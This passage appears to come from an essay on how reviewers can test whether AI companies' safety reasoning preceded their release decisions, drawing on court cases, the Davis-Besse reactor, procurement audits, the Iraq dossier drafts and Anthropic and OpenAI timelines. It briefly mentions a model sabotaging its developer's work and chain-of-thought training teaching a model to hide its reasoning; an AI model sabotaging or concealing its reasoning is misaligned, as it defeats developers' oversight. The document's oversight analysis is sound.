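The majority found further support in the assessment, which described the remaining decision as whether to support the tribe, something NOAA had already promised to do. The assessment also warned that any sign of withdrawing support would probably cause a difficult controversy with the tribe. That is a reason to keep the promise, but it is unrelated to how whaling would affect the whales. A reviewer of a safety argument can look for similar passages that give the trouble of backing out as a reason to go ahead.

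The holding covered only the unusual case of an agency that signed a firm contract before doing any study. The judges said an agency may openly prefer one option before it studies the effects, and its officials need not be impartial in their own minds.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, calling the question of timing close. The majority dated the commitment from the government's promise to the tribe. Kleinfeld thought it came later, because the tribe could not hunt until the Commission had approved a quota and NOAA had issued regulations, which the 1997 agreement, unlike the first, did not oblige NOAA to issue. On his reading, the assessment was in time if it came before the last government decision that could stop the hunt.

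For an AI release, the date the company commits and the date the risk begins can be far apart, and either can come first. A company may sign a contract months before any customer can use the model. But the risk that the model will sabotage the company's own work begins on the first day of internal use, perhaps long before anyone has made a promise. A reviewer should therefore record both dates and say which risk each belongs to.

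Kleinfeld also objected that nobody had found anything wrong with the assessment, so the court had no reason to throw it out. He predicted that if courts punish agencies for recording their preferences, officials will push them "off the written record into the land of winks and nods". Reviewers of AI companies face the same problem. If they treat every enthusiastic early message as proof of bad faith, cautious companies will write fewer messages, and the record will get worse. This objection is weaker when the majority's approach rests on a contract, since companies can't do without contracts.

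The court set aside the finding of no significant impact, suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment. It worried that the same agency would reach the same conclusion, but decided it could not immediately order a full impact statement. It ruled that if the case came back, the government would have to show that the second assessment had been objective. The dispute came back in the Ninth Circuit's *Anderson v. Evans*, and this time the court required the full statement.

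Two later decisions read the commitment test narrowly. In *WildWest Institute v. Bull* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had not committed itself by marking trees for cutting before it finished its impact statement, since it could still choose another plan. In *Forest Guardians v. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010), the Tenth Circuit asked whether the agency had bound itself to a plan that depended on the study reaching a certain result. Money already spent does not meet that standard. Halden's contract probably would, because Halden could deliver Heron on time only if its staff found the model safe.

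### A reactor that stayed open

At the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, the evidence came before the decision but supported the opposite choice, and the written reasons came a year later. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the episode in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

In 2001, inspectors found cracks in tubes that pass through the steel lid of one plant's reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, asked operators of similar plants to inspect their own tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the tubes required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refueling.

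In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. Within the next two months, they decided that it probably failed that one too. The agency drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November, it told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to lower the operating temperature slightly, name an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within several days.

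When FirstEnergy finally inspected the reactor, it found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, not designed to hold pressure, kept the cooling water in.

In December 2001, the NRC told FirstEnergy that its assessment would follow in the near future, but it didn't send the assessment until December 2002. The four-page evaluation in it did not fully explain how the plant satisfied the safety principles. By then, everyone involved knew about the hole, so the writers had a motive to make the earlier decision look reasonable.

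GAO tried to determine whether the agency had acted on the reasons in the letter. The letter drew partly on a preliminary staff assessment of crack growth dated 6 November 2001, about a month before the decision. But GAO found no record of the meeting at which the agency decided to let the plant run, and no sign that staff had ever discussed how their view of the five principles had changed. One official called the company's measures "window dressing". Staff did think one measure mattered, the assignment of an operator to emergency cooling, but after agreeing to the delay the NRC learned that the operator would also have other duties.

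The risk estimate raises the same difficulty. NRC staff put the chance that a tube would fail at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give roughly 1 in 18,500 per year. The agency's guidance at the time was not to normally approve a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year, so the estimate was over five times that limit. Officials later argued in defense that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. The December 2002 letter put the risk for that period at 1 in 200,000, still ten times the limit in separate guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules.

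When GAO asked about the figure, NRC officials said it was not the one they had used, but GAO found nothing in the agency's files to support this. One official said the estimate had persuaded him to accept the delay. Another said he had ignored it. A third said he had wanted the plant closed by the end of December because the data were too weak to rely on.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had mainly wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency denied this, and GAO found no evidence in the records for or against it. Because the decision was undocumented, neither the agency nor its critics could prove whether money drove it.

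The NRC's executive director replied that GAO's draft contained factual errors but that the agency agreed with many of its findings (Travers 2004). According to GAO, the agency also accepted that it had not properly documented the Davis-Besse decision.

Davis-Besse would have passed a simple check on commitment, because nothing the NRC did in December was irreversible in the Ninth Circuit's sense. The agency could have ordered a shutdown on any day between December and February. For this record, it is more useful to ask what the staff learned between September, when they found that the plant failed four of five principles, and December, when the agency let it keep running. GAO could not find a written answer. A reviewer of an AI release should ask the same question wherever a team's last written view was unfavorable and the company released the model anyway.

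### Purchase orders dated after the invoice

Auditors check whether approval came before action thousands of times in a single job. In a well-run purchasing department, a manager approves an order before anyone places it. The supplier then delivers the goods and sends an invoice, and the company pays. *Process Mining for Financial Auditing* (Jans and Eulerich, 2022) describes approval before purchase as one of the controls that auditors test. In what auditors call maverick buying, an employee buys something first and creates the purchase order when the invoice arrives. The approval is then worthless because the company already owes the money.

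Auditors can check a document's history in event logs, where business software automatically records who did what and when. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi explain why such a log is better evidence than the finished document. In their example, an invoice for $120 carries the date 10 February and two signatures. The log shows that an employee named Mike entered it on 12 February for $100. Twenty minutes later, John raised the amount to $120, and a minute after that he signed it. The invoice doesn't show the later entry date, the original amount or the order of these steps.

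Jans and colleagues tried the approach on 10,000 lines from purchase orders at a European financial services company, using software to reconstruct the sequence of steps behind each line. In the most common sequence, which accounted for 3,066 lines, staff created the order, signed it, released it, received an invoice and paid. Eight sequences covered 91% of the lines. The other 900 or so lines had taken rarer routes and deserved a closer look. The software could also test specific rules. Every payment had an earlier invoice with the same reference number, as it should. But in 21 cases the same person released an order and recorded the goods as received, which the company's system was not set up to prevent.

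Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) then applied the method at a leading global bank. In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, they found numerous suspect transactions, including payments that nobody had approved. The bank's internal auditors had missed these transactions when they examined the same data by conventional methods. Conventional audits concentrate on amounts, and an unapproved payment can be for the right amount.

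Handler and Preslmayr (2023), both from the City of Vienna, describe a similar audit in more detail in *Case Study*. They found that about 7% of the purchases began with an invoice and the order came later. They took this as a sign that some employees had bypassed the formal procurement process.

They also found that 17% of the orders the city had been invoiced for had never been released. This share was higher than the 7% but harmless, because all of those orders were for office supplies, which needed no release. In this kind of audit, a reviewer has to know which approval each act required to tell a violation from an exemption.

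Staff can also alter a request after the approval. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) describes employees who deliberately showed managers a low figure on purchase requests, then raised it after approval to match a larger order. The approval came first, but it was for a smaller amount. An AI company could similarly approve an early version of a model and release a later one, or approve access for fifty testers and then open it to everybody. A reviewer should therefore check what the signatory approved as well as when.

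An AI developer already has much of the data such a test would need, since its servers record when each group of users first gains access to a model. A reviewer could compare those times with the approvals that the company's policy requires for release to staff, partners and the public. This would quickly show any release that went ahead without approval, but QinetiQ, the adviser on the Nimrod aircraft, would have passed because the test can't show whether an approver has read anything.

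### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software, and did not sell the model to the public. Anthropic has published enough dates for outsiders to build a timeline, though some dates are missing.

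| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 24 February | Anthropic carries out a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model might act against its developers' wishes |
| 24 February | Staff begin to use an early version; a new version of Anthropic's scaling policy takes effect, and the company publishes a risk report under it |
| Some weeks before 7 April | The launch partners get access |
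| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card and an alignment risk update |

There are at least three commitment points, each with its own body of evidence. For internal use, the point is 24 February. Anthropic could easily have withdrawn the model from its staff the next day, so a judge applying the *Metcalf* majority's test might see no commitment at all. But any risk that the model would sabotage the company's systems began on the 24th. Only what Anthropic already knew from the 24-hour review and from whatever staff had noticed during training could have protected it then, and anything learned in March came too late to inform that decision.

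The timing of the review counts in Anthropic's favor. According to the system card, the company opened internal access only after the review had succeeded. A one-day review can catch gross misbehavior, but it can hardly catch problems that appear only after weeks of ordinary work. A reviewer would want to know which result would have kept the model from the staff on 24 February, and whether anyone had written that down beforehand.

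For partner access, the relevant evidence is whatever Anthropic had when the first partner received the model. By Anthropic's own account, that was weeks before the announcement, so the 7 April risk update could have informed that step only if its analysis was essentially finished by then. The public announcement is the easiest of the three to assess, because the update and the system card came out the same day.

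Outside readers noticed that Anthropic published its risk report and began using Mythos internally on the same day, 24 February. The new policy required a risk report to cover every public model, and any internally used model that Anthropic judged could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. If staff already had Mythos when the report came out, one could argue that the report should have covered it. Some readers suspected that the company had arranged the dates to keep it out. But as one reader pointed out, a company with that aim would have started internal use on the 25th. Doing both on the same day leaves the order unclear, which would not serve that aim well. The public record gives no times of day, but a reviewer with access to Anthropic's servers could settle the order in minutes.

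### Did Anthropic publish too late?

An outside critic went further and argued that Anthropic had broken its own policy. The policy had two deadlines that might apply. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed that report's analysis. If it deployed a riskier model only internally, it had 30 days to do the same.

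On the first deadline, the critic argues that Anthropic treated the April release as a public deployment, since it cited the policy's provision on public deployments in the system card to explain why it was publishing. But this release reached only a limited set of organizations, including about 40 beyond the launch partners. If that release was public, so was the earlier one to the partners, and the discussion was due weeks before 7 April. The critic added that the partners' software runs much of the internet, so a misaligned model could do more damage there than almost anywhere else.

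The opposing reading is that "public deployment" means that an ordinary member of the public can use the model. On that view, Mythos had not been publicly deployed even by 7 April, and Anthropic published more than it had to. The awkward passage in the system card might be left over from a time when the company planned a general release. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase better, but under it the policy does not address a release to a few outside organizations, which is what happened.

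The critic seems to have the better argument, mainly because Anthropic applied the clause to itself, but that argument isn't conclusive because the policy did not define the term.

The critic thought the second deadline less clear. Counting 24 February as the first day, 30 days ended on 25 March, and Anthropic published 13 days later, on 7 April. But the duty applied only if Anthropic had determined that Mythos posed significant additional risks. In the risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk in the relevant category as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Whether that counts as significant depends on what the word means. Even if it does, the policy set no date by which Anthropic had to make the determination. If Anthropic made it on 9 March or later, it published on time.

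A deadline that starts when a company classifies a risk gives the company a reason to delay the classification. The rule as written let the company begin internal use before classifying the risk, and an outsider can't tell from the published documents whether it did. If the rule had required classification before internal use, a reviewer could compare the two dates.

Both disputes are about when Anthropic published, and neither establishes when its staff did their reasoning. The dates now public are consistent with two possibilities. Staff may have finished the analysis in the risk update before the first partner got access, then spent several weeks editing it. In that case the analysis could have changed the decision, even if Anthropic missed a deadline. Or they may have begun it in late March, to have something ready for the announcement. In that case the partners were already using a model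 that nobody had fully assessed, even if Anthropic met every deadline on the generous reading.

The sabotage risk report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, illustrates the first possibility. Anthropic published it on 10 February 2026 and described it as prepared at the model's launch. If that description is right, the later publication date is not evidence against the reasoning. A reviewer could test the description by asking for the version that existed on launch day and a list of who had received it. Without those, the reviewer has only the company's word about the timing, which still has some value because it is a specific claim that an auditor with access could prove false.

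### OpenAI's safety board

Sworn testimony can supply dates that a company never published. During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court heard testimony that GPT-4 was in use in India before OpenAI's safety board reviewed it. The two sides also argued over the board's part in the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model.

The India episode, as the testimony describes it, is like a purchase order created after the invoice. People were already using the model, so the board could no longer prevent that first deployment, though it could still have stopped the model from spreading further. The testimony concerns whether the company's required review could change the company's schedule, and one skipped review matters to that question even if the model was harmless. The testimony does not establish that GPT-4 was dangerous, or that it went untested, since engineers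 can test a model thoroughly without telling a board.

The Vienna office supplies are a useful comparison for GPT-4 Turbo. A missing review is a violation only if the rules required one, so we first need to establish whether this model had to go to the board. If OpenAI held that it didn't, the natural evidence would be a written exemption, dated before the launch and signed by somebody with the authority to grant it. An exemption first stated after a colleague asked about the missing review would be much weaker evidence. It could still be correct, just as an employee may have bought office supplies without knowing that the purchase needed no approval.

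## What do drafts and version histories reveal?

Halden's biology team wrote up its conclusion on 20 April, ten days after the company signed its contract. The team may have reached the conclusion earlier and documented it late, or it may have put the argument together after the signing. Drafts of the write-up are better evidence than its date, because they can show a reviewer which claims changed after the signing and whether anything the team had learned explains the changes.

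### Comparing drafts claim by claim

A table with a row for each claim and a column for each draft is more useful than software that highlights every changed word, since most of those changes won't matter. Each cell records the wording, the stated confidence, the caveats, the evidence cited and who edited the passage. Halden's table might look like this.

| Claim | 20 April draft | 27 April draft | System card, 6 May |
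|---|---|---|---|
| Heron gives amateurs little help with pathogens | "Probably adds little." Caveat: the volunteers had only two days. Evidence: March tests. Editor: biology team | "Adds little." No caveat. Evidence: March tests. Editor: launch manager | "Adds no meaningful help." No caveat. Evidence: March tests. Editor: press office |
| Heron gives criminals little help with break-ins | "Not yet known." Evidence: none. Editor: security team | "Probably adds little." Caveat: the tests covered only small networks. Evidence: tests finished on 22 April. Editor: security team | Unchanged |

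Both claims grew stronger. The security team changed its claim because its tests had finished. Nobody at Halden learned anything new about pathogens after March, yet the launch manager removed "probably" and the caveat, and the press office then changed "little" to "no meaningful help".

Reviewers should look for claims that grow stronger or lose a caveat between drafts with no new evidence. Such a change isn't proof of anything. The biologists may have been too cautious at first, and a colleague who knew the tests may have told them so. The launch manager may have moved the caveat to an appendix to save space. For each such change, the reviewer should find out who asked for it, and whether the reason was about the evidence ("Two days was enough, see the pilot study") or the reader ("This will worry the customer").

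The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose a reviewer finds eight claims that were reworded without new evidence, and all eight became stronger. If the editors were only tidying, and each change independently had an even chance of strengthening or weakening a claim, the probability of this would be 1 in 256. The true probability is higher, because specialists often understate their findings at first and one editor may have made all eight changes for the same reason. But if that reason was an instruction to make the document stronger, the instruction is itself an important finding.

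### When the first draft already contains the conclusion

A conclusion can appear in the earliest draft for ordinary reasons. Authors copy the previous report and change the details, and many people write down a conclusion to see whether they can support it. A reviewer who finds one there would therefore usually be wrong to see the writer as Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who writes the bottom line first. Halden's biologists had made up their minds in March, so a first draft in April without their conclusion would have been odd. A draft with the conclusion left blank doesn't prove that the writer was undecided either, since a writer with a fixed answer can fill it in last.

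A first draft is much more revealing if it includes a result that did not exist yet. If Halden's draft of 20 April had included the claim that the hacking tests found little risk, the writer could not have taken this from the final results, which arrived two days later. The reviewer would ask whether the writer had seen partial results or had assumed the answer.

Later drafts can also show that a team let evidence change its conclusion, even if it wrote that conclusion on the first day. For example, the conclusion may have narrowed from "safe to sell" to "safe to sell to vetted customers" after the hacking tests.

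### The "45 minutes" claim

On 24 September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to win support for its policy. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies and other senior officials, took responsibility for the text, and its chairman, John Scarlett, ran the drafting. According to the dossier, Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

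In May 2003, the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan reported a source's allegation that Downing Street, the prime minister's office, had ordered officials to have the dossier "sexed up". David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had spoken to Gilligan, died that July. Lord Hutton, the judge who investigated his death, published the drafts. The Hutton Inquiry's *The issues which arise*, a chapter of its January 2004 report, traces the claim through them. For a single claim, it is easier to give each draft a row in the table instead of a column.

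| Date in 2002 | Document | Summary | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Draft dossier | No mention | No mention |
| 5 September | Classified assessment | | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions "from forward-deployed storage sites" could be ready to fire within 45 minutes |
| 9 September | Classified assessment | | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions could be ready within 20 to 45 minutes |
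| 10–11 September | Draft dossier | Recent intelligence "indicates" that Iraq "could deploy" the weapons | Intelligence "has suggested" that the military "would be able to use" them |
| 16 September | Draft dossier | Intelligence "allows us to judge" that some "could be ready" | The military "may be able to deploy" them |
| 19 September | Draft dossier | "We judge" that some "are deployable" | The military "are able to deploy" them; in a second passage, "intelligence indicates" this |
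| 24 September | Published dossier | As on 19 September, with the claim also in Tony Blair's foreword | As on 19 September |

The claim's absence from the June draft is not suspicious, because the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, received the report behind it only on 29 August. The change from "may be able" to "are able" between 16 and 19 September is more suspicious, because the drafters were still relying on the same report. That report came from a single source, who was passing on what a senior Iraqi officer had said.

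People had asked for both stronger and weaker wording. On 11 September, a member of Scarlett's staff emailed the agencies that Downing Street wanted the dossier "as strong as possible within the bounds of available intelligence". On 17 September, an analyst in the Defence Intelligence Staff, the defense ministry's intelligence arm, objected that the summary's wording was "rather strong" for a claim from one source, and proposed "intelligence suggests". The same day, Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, pointed out that "may" in the main text was weaker than the summary. Scarlett replied on 18 September that his staff had "tightened" the language.

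Scarlett testified that Campbell's memo had not caused the change. He said his staff had discussed the mismatch at a meeting that morning, before the memo arrived, and had decided to follow the original intelligence report, which had no "may" in it, and the assessment of 9 September. A lawyer at the inquiry raised the BBC's suggestion that the drafters should have weakened the summary instead. Scarlett answered that the summary gave the committee's judgment, which also drew on what the committee already knew about Iraq's forces, and that nobody can attach "intelligence suggests" to a judgment.

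The table can be used to partly check this explanation. The 9 September assessment used "indicates", and, as Scarlett said, one passage in the main text of the 19 September draft keeps "intelligence indicates". But the list of main conclusions at the start of the same chapter says without any qualifier that the military "are able" to deploy the weapons. His explanation fits the main-text passage better than the list.

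Scarlett's response to Campbell's memo also provides evidence in his favor, because it shows that the drafters did not simply obey Downing Street. Campbell had noticed a second mismatch of the same kind. In the summary, Saddam Hussein's sons had the authority to order the use of the weapons, while in the main text they only "may have" it. Scarlett replied that the intelligence supported only "may have", and this time his staff weakened the summary. He also refused to write that Iraq had "secured" uranium from Africa, because the intelligence supported only "sought". He added a figure about aluminum tubes to the summary as Campbell wished, but removed it a day later because of new exchanges with intelligence contacts.

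Another change is harder to defend. The draft of 19 September described Saddam as willing to use chemical and biological weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". That afternoon, 45 minutes after the deadline for comments, Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, emailed that this was "a bit of a problem" because it supported a newspaper columnist's argument that Iraq would be a threat only if attacked. Powell also recalled intelligence about plans to use the weapons against Western forces. The next day's draft omitted the condition.

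Scarlett testified that the email prompted his staff to look again, but that they used their own judgment and found recent reports that gave a broader picture. Those reports may well justify the edit. But committee members had already seen the condition in three drafts, and the drafters noticed the problem with it only when someone pointed out that it weakened the case.

A comparison that starts with the first draft of the dossier misses the earliest lost caveat. Between 5 and 9 September, the staff deleted "from forward-deployed storage sites" because the original report did not contain those words. They still believed that the report referred to such sites, and to battlefield munitions such as mortar shells. The edit brought the sentence closer to its source but made it easier to misread. The dossier's readers never learned that the claim concerned battlefield weapons, and some newspapers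 ran headlines about long-range missiles. A claim-by-draft table therefore needs columns for the drafters' source documents.

The wording in each cell should also be copied from the draft itself. A passage on these changes in Hutton's report attributes wording from the 10–11 September draft to the 16 September summary. A reader who relied on that passage would miss the change from "recent intelligence indicates" to "allows us to judge".

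### What the inquiries concluded

Hutton found that the committee had fully approved the dossier and that Scarlett had accepted only suggestions consistent with the intelligence. He called the "sexed up" allegation unfounded because listeners would have taken it to mean that the government had added intelligence it knew or believed to be false or unreliable. He accepted that the phrase could fit if it meant only that the drafters had made the case as strong as the intelligence allowed. He also could not rule out that Blair's wish for a strong dossier had "subconsciously influenced" them. Russo's experiments on predecisional distortion make this quite plausible.

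A committee under Lord Butler reviewed the intelligence in July 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the review found "no evidence of deliberate distortion" by officials, but concluded that the intelligence had borne more weight than it could support. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes its finding that the judgments went to, but not beyond, "the outer limits of the intelligence available". The review also called it a "serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about these limits clear enough. According to The Independent's summary, Butler thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should not have used the 45-minute claim without stating what it was believed to refer to. The omission had led people to suspect that the drafters included the claim because it was eye-catching.

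A third inquiry, into the Iraq war as a whole, reached a similar view in *Iraq WMD Assessments, July to September 2002* (2016). It found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text. But it rejected Blair's claim in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and found that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told him this was not established.

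The first draft of the foreword already included the phrase "beyond doubt", along with a caveat, later removed, that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London or anywhere else in Britain. The foreword was Blair's own statement, so the table should list it separately from the text that Scarlett's staff drafted. The Independent's *How that dossier got tougher and tougher* contrasts a "probably" in the main draft of 10–11 September with Blair's "beyond doubt", as though the same people had strengthened a single sentence.

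So strengthening the wording without new evidence did lead to claims that were too strong, but taking this as proof that the drafters were lying would have contradicted all three inquiries.

### Missing drafts

Hutton did not have every draft. In 2008, a tribunal ruling forced the Foreign Office to release one by its press secretary, John Williams. New Statesman (2008) reported that it was dated 9 September, a day before what the government had always called the first full draft, and that the government had initially withheld it from Hutton. The magazine took this as proof that press officers were strengthening the dossier just when the 45-minute claim went in. The draft does show that a press officer was writing a version then, but a reviewer would have to compare Williams's sentences with Scarlett's to find out whether any of it reached the published dossier.

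Counting the documents from each day can reveal possible gaps in a record. After the Cabinet Office admitted that it held unreleased comments on two of the drafts, a journalist writing for Index on Censorship checked the papers on the Hutton Inquiry's website and found just two documents for 12 and 13 September, although other days had ten or more. A low count doesn't prove that documents are missing, but these were working days in the middle of a rushed project. A reviewer at an AI company could count drafts and comments per day and ask about any gap just before a launch.

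Missing evidence can also make an innocent change look suspicious. Brian Jones, who led the Defence Intelligence Staff's analysts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, complained in writing on 19 September that the dossier's claims were stronger than the intelligence his branch had seen, but added that he understood it had not received some of the intelligence. A reviewer who finds no new evidence between two drafts can ask whether the drafters had some that they could not share.

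### From trial protocol to published paper

The Iraqi drafts were written days apart and covered the same claims. In clinical trials, the versions to compare are the protocol and the paper published at the end. The protocol sets out, before the trial, how the researchers will judge the drug. Its most important item is the primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the drug worked.

*Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (Vedula, Bero and colleagues, 2009) compared trial protocols with published papers for gabapentin, which Parke-Davis and later Pfizer had promoted for unapproved uses such as migraine and bipolar disorder. The researchers had internal company documents for 20 trials, which had come to light through litigation. The companies had published 12 of these trials, and in 8 of the 12 the primary outcome in the paper differed from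 the one in the protocol.

The protocols of the published trials named 21 primary outcomes. The papers left out 6 of these and demoted 4 to secondary outcomes. They presented 28 primary outcomes, 12 of which were new.

The changes favored the drug. When gabapentin failed on the primary outcome in a trial's protocol, the companies either did not publish the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome during a trial, such as an unreliable measurement, and a single change would mean little. But those reasons should not arise mainly in trials where the drug failed. Because trials are now publicly registered, outsiders can make part of this comparison between protocol and publication without a lawsuit.

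An AI developer's test plan corresponds to the protocol, and its system card corresponds to the paper. If Halden planned to measure whether volunteers could complete a whole laboratory procedure, but its system card reports only their scores on a written quiz, the reviewer should ask for the results of the procedure. Everything in the card may be true, and a reader who has only the card can't tell that the measure changed.

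### One word in Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic lists its edits to published system cards in a changelog, so outsiders can try the method on a real case. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company restated an earlier promise to write a sabotage risk report, which assesses the danger that a model might act harmfully on its own, for certain future models. On 10 February, it changed "all future models" in that passage to "all future frontier models". Adding a limiting word to a published safety promise invites suspicion. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the new wording accurately mirrored the original commitment in the card for Claude Opus 4.5.

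The obvious check is to read the original. These are the three wordings.

| Document | Models that get a sabotage risk report |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities" |
| Opus 4.6 card, as first published | "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" |
| Opus 4.6 card, from 10 February 2026 | "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" |

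Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 does contain "frontier", so the explanation holds for the word that changed. But the new wording still omits "clearly", which makes the promise sound stricter than the original, since a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 would now need a report. A company that wanted to narrow its promise would hardly have restored only one of the two limiting words. It seems much more likely that the company paraphrased the original carelessly and then missed a word when correcting it.

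Anthropic could in theory have edited the older card to match. The card's changelog lists changes on 24 and 25 November and 5 December 2025, none of them to this passage. Anthropic writes the changelog itself, so a copy an outsider saved in November would be stronger evidence.

The reviewer should also consider who could have benefited from the edit. Opus 4.6 needed a report under any of the three wordings, and Anthropic published one on the day of the edit, with the corrected sentence quoted in its introduction. The word "frontier", which the passage doesn't define, would matter only for a model that beat Opus 4.5 without counting as a frontier model, such as a later, cheaper one. If Anthropic released such a model soon afterwards without a report, the reviewer would have reason to examine the edit again.

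In another entry in these changelogs, Anthropic weakened a claim and named the new evidence, which is the reverse of the suspicious pattern. On 6 March, it lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% because better cheating-detection software had flagged three more answers.

On 5 December, after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic added a paragraph to the model's card to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. This edit deserves more attention than the one concerning "frontier", because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The natural explanation is that Anthropic was late in documenting what it had done, and this could be checked against the training records.

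Anthropic stated that it had prepared the sabotage risk report by the launch of Opus 4.6. In the first version of the model's *System Card* (2026), before any changelog entry, it had already written that it had "prepared" the report and would publish it shortly, so it did not come up with this description when the report came out.

### Watching safety policies from outside

Some developers don't keep a changelog, and a changelog lists only what its writers chose to include. Outsiders therefore save copies of companies' pages and compare them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does this for AI developers' safety policies and commitments. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported the group's finding that Anthropic had removed several voluntary safety commitments from its website without announcing the change. Anthropic had made these commitments with the Biden administration in 2023.

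Anthropic responded that it remained committed to those pledges and would add a section to the site showing how its work matched them. The deletion was not evidence that the company had dropped the pledges. The watchdog made Anthropic explain itself in public, so later reviewers have a dated statement to hold the company to.

Published versions alone give an incomplete account of how a document changed, even if their dates are genuine. The table's editor column stays empty because a company signs its documents as a whole, and the only reasons available for the edits are those the company gives. If a page changes twice between two saved copies, the copies show only one change. The published record also begins after the most important edits. Even a careful changelog of the Iraq dossier starting on 24 September would not have shown outsiders that "may" had become "are" the week before.

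Publishing a changelog also exposes a careful company to suspicion that a secretive one avoids. Readers could question the word "frontier" only because Anthropic had recorded adding it, so Judge Kleinfeld's warning about the written record applies to changelogs too.

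## What does it mean when the conclusion or the reasons change?

Comparing drafts mostly reveals changes of wording. A company may also reverse its conclusion, or keep the conclusion and replace the argument for it.

Halden's conclusion would have changed after new evidence if its hacking tests had gone badly on 22 April and the company had restricted Heron to vetted customers. It would have changed without new evidence if managers had wanted extra safeguards against questions about pathogens on 20 April and no longer wanted them a week later, though nobody had run a test in between.

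In another version, the decision never changes. Halden says it is selling Heron because the model adds little to what a good library offers. In June, an outside biologist shows that the March tests were flawed, and Halden replies that its filters block dangerous questions anyway. In July, a hobbyist gets past the filters, and Halden points out that competitors' models offer the same help. Each reason sounded sufficient when Halden gave it, but Halden kept selling Heron after losing two of them.

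| Pattern | What it usually suggests | How that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion changes after new evidence | Evidence could influence the decision | Managers kept commissioning tests until one reassured them |
| The conclusion changes without new evidence | Somebody wanted a different answer | Somebody found a mistake in the reasoning or corrected a slip |
| The decision stays fixed while the reasons change | The stated reasons did not produce the decision | The company had several good reasons and gave them one at a time |

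Correcting a slip can look like an alarming change of conclusion. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low". Anthropic explained in the changelog that the summary had not matched section 2.4 of the card. A copy from before that date would show whether this is right, because section 2.4 should already say "very low".

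A company with several good reasons should become less confident when it loses one. Suppose Halden thought its library comparison had a 90% chance of being right and its filters had an 80% chance of holding, and that Heron would be dangerous only if both failed. If the failures are independent, the chance of danger is 10% × 20%, or 2%. If the biologist's criticism then lowers the library comparison's chance of being right to 50%, the chance of danger rises to 10%. Halden might still reasonably sell Heron, but its documents should record that its estimate of the risk is now five times as high. If they don't, the library comparison probably never supported the decision.

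### Why American courts refuse late reasons

In the United States, the rule against late reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). A utility company's managers bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was reviewing the company's plan to reorganize. The Commission refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, saying that courts had long forbidden such dealing by managers.

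The Supreme Court found that the earlier court decisions the Commission had relied on did not support its order. The Commission's lawyers then offered other reasons, including its experience with reorganizations. The Court refused to consider them because the Commission had not relied on them when it decided. A court must judge an agency's order on the reasons the agency gave, even if a better argument exists.

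The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result and this time gave its own experience as the reason. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order, with Justice Robert Jackson dissenting.

Under the 1943 ruling, the Commission had to do the reasoning and answer for it, because Congress had given it the decision. The ruling did not find that the lawyers' reasons were false or insincere. A safety reviewer has a similar interest in hearing from the people who approved a release. If Halden's press office thinks of the argument about competitors' models in July, the argument may be correct, but nobody with the power to stop Heron had weighed it. Sending the question back to the people who approved the release may not change the answer, but they would have to adopt or reject the argument.

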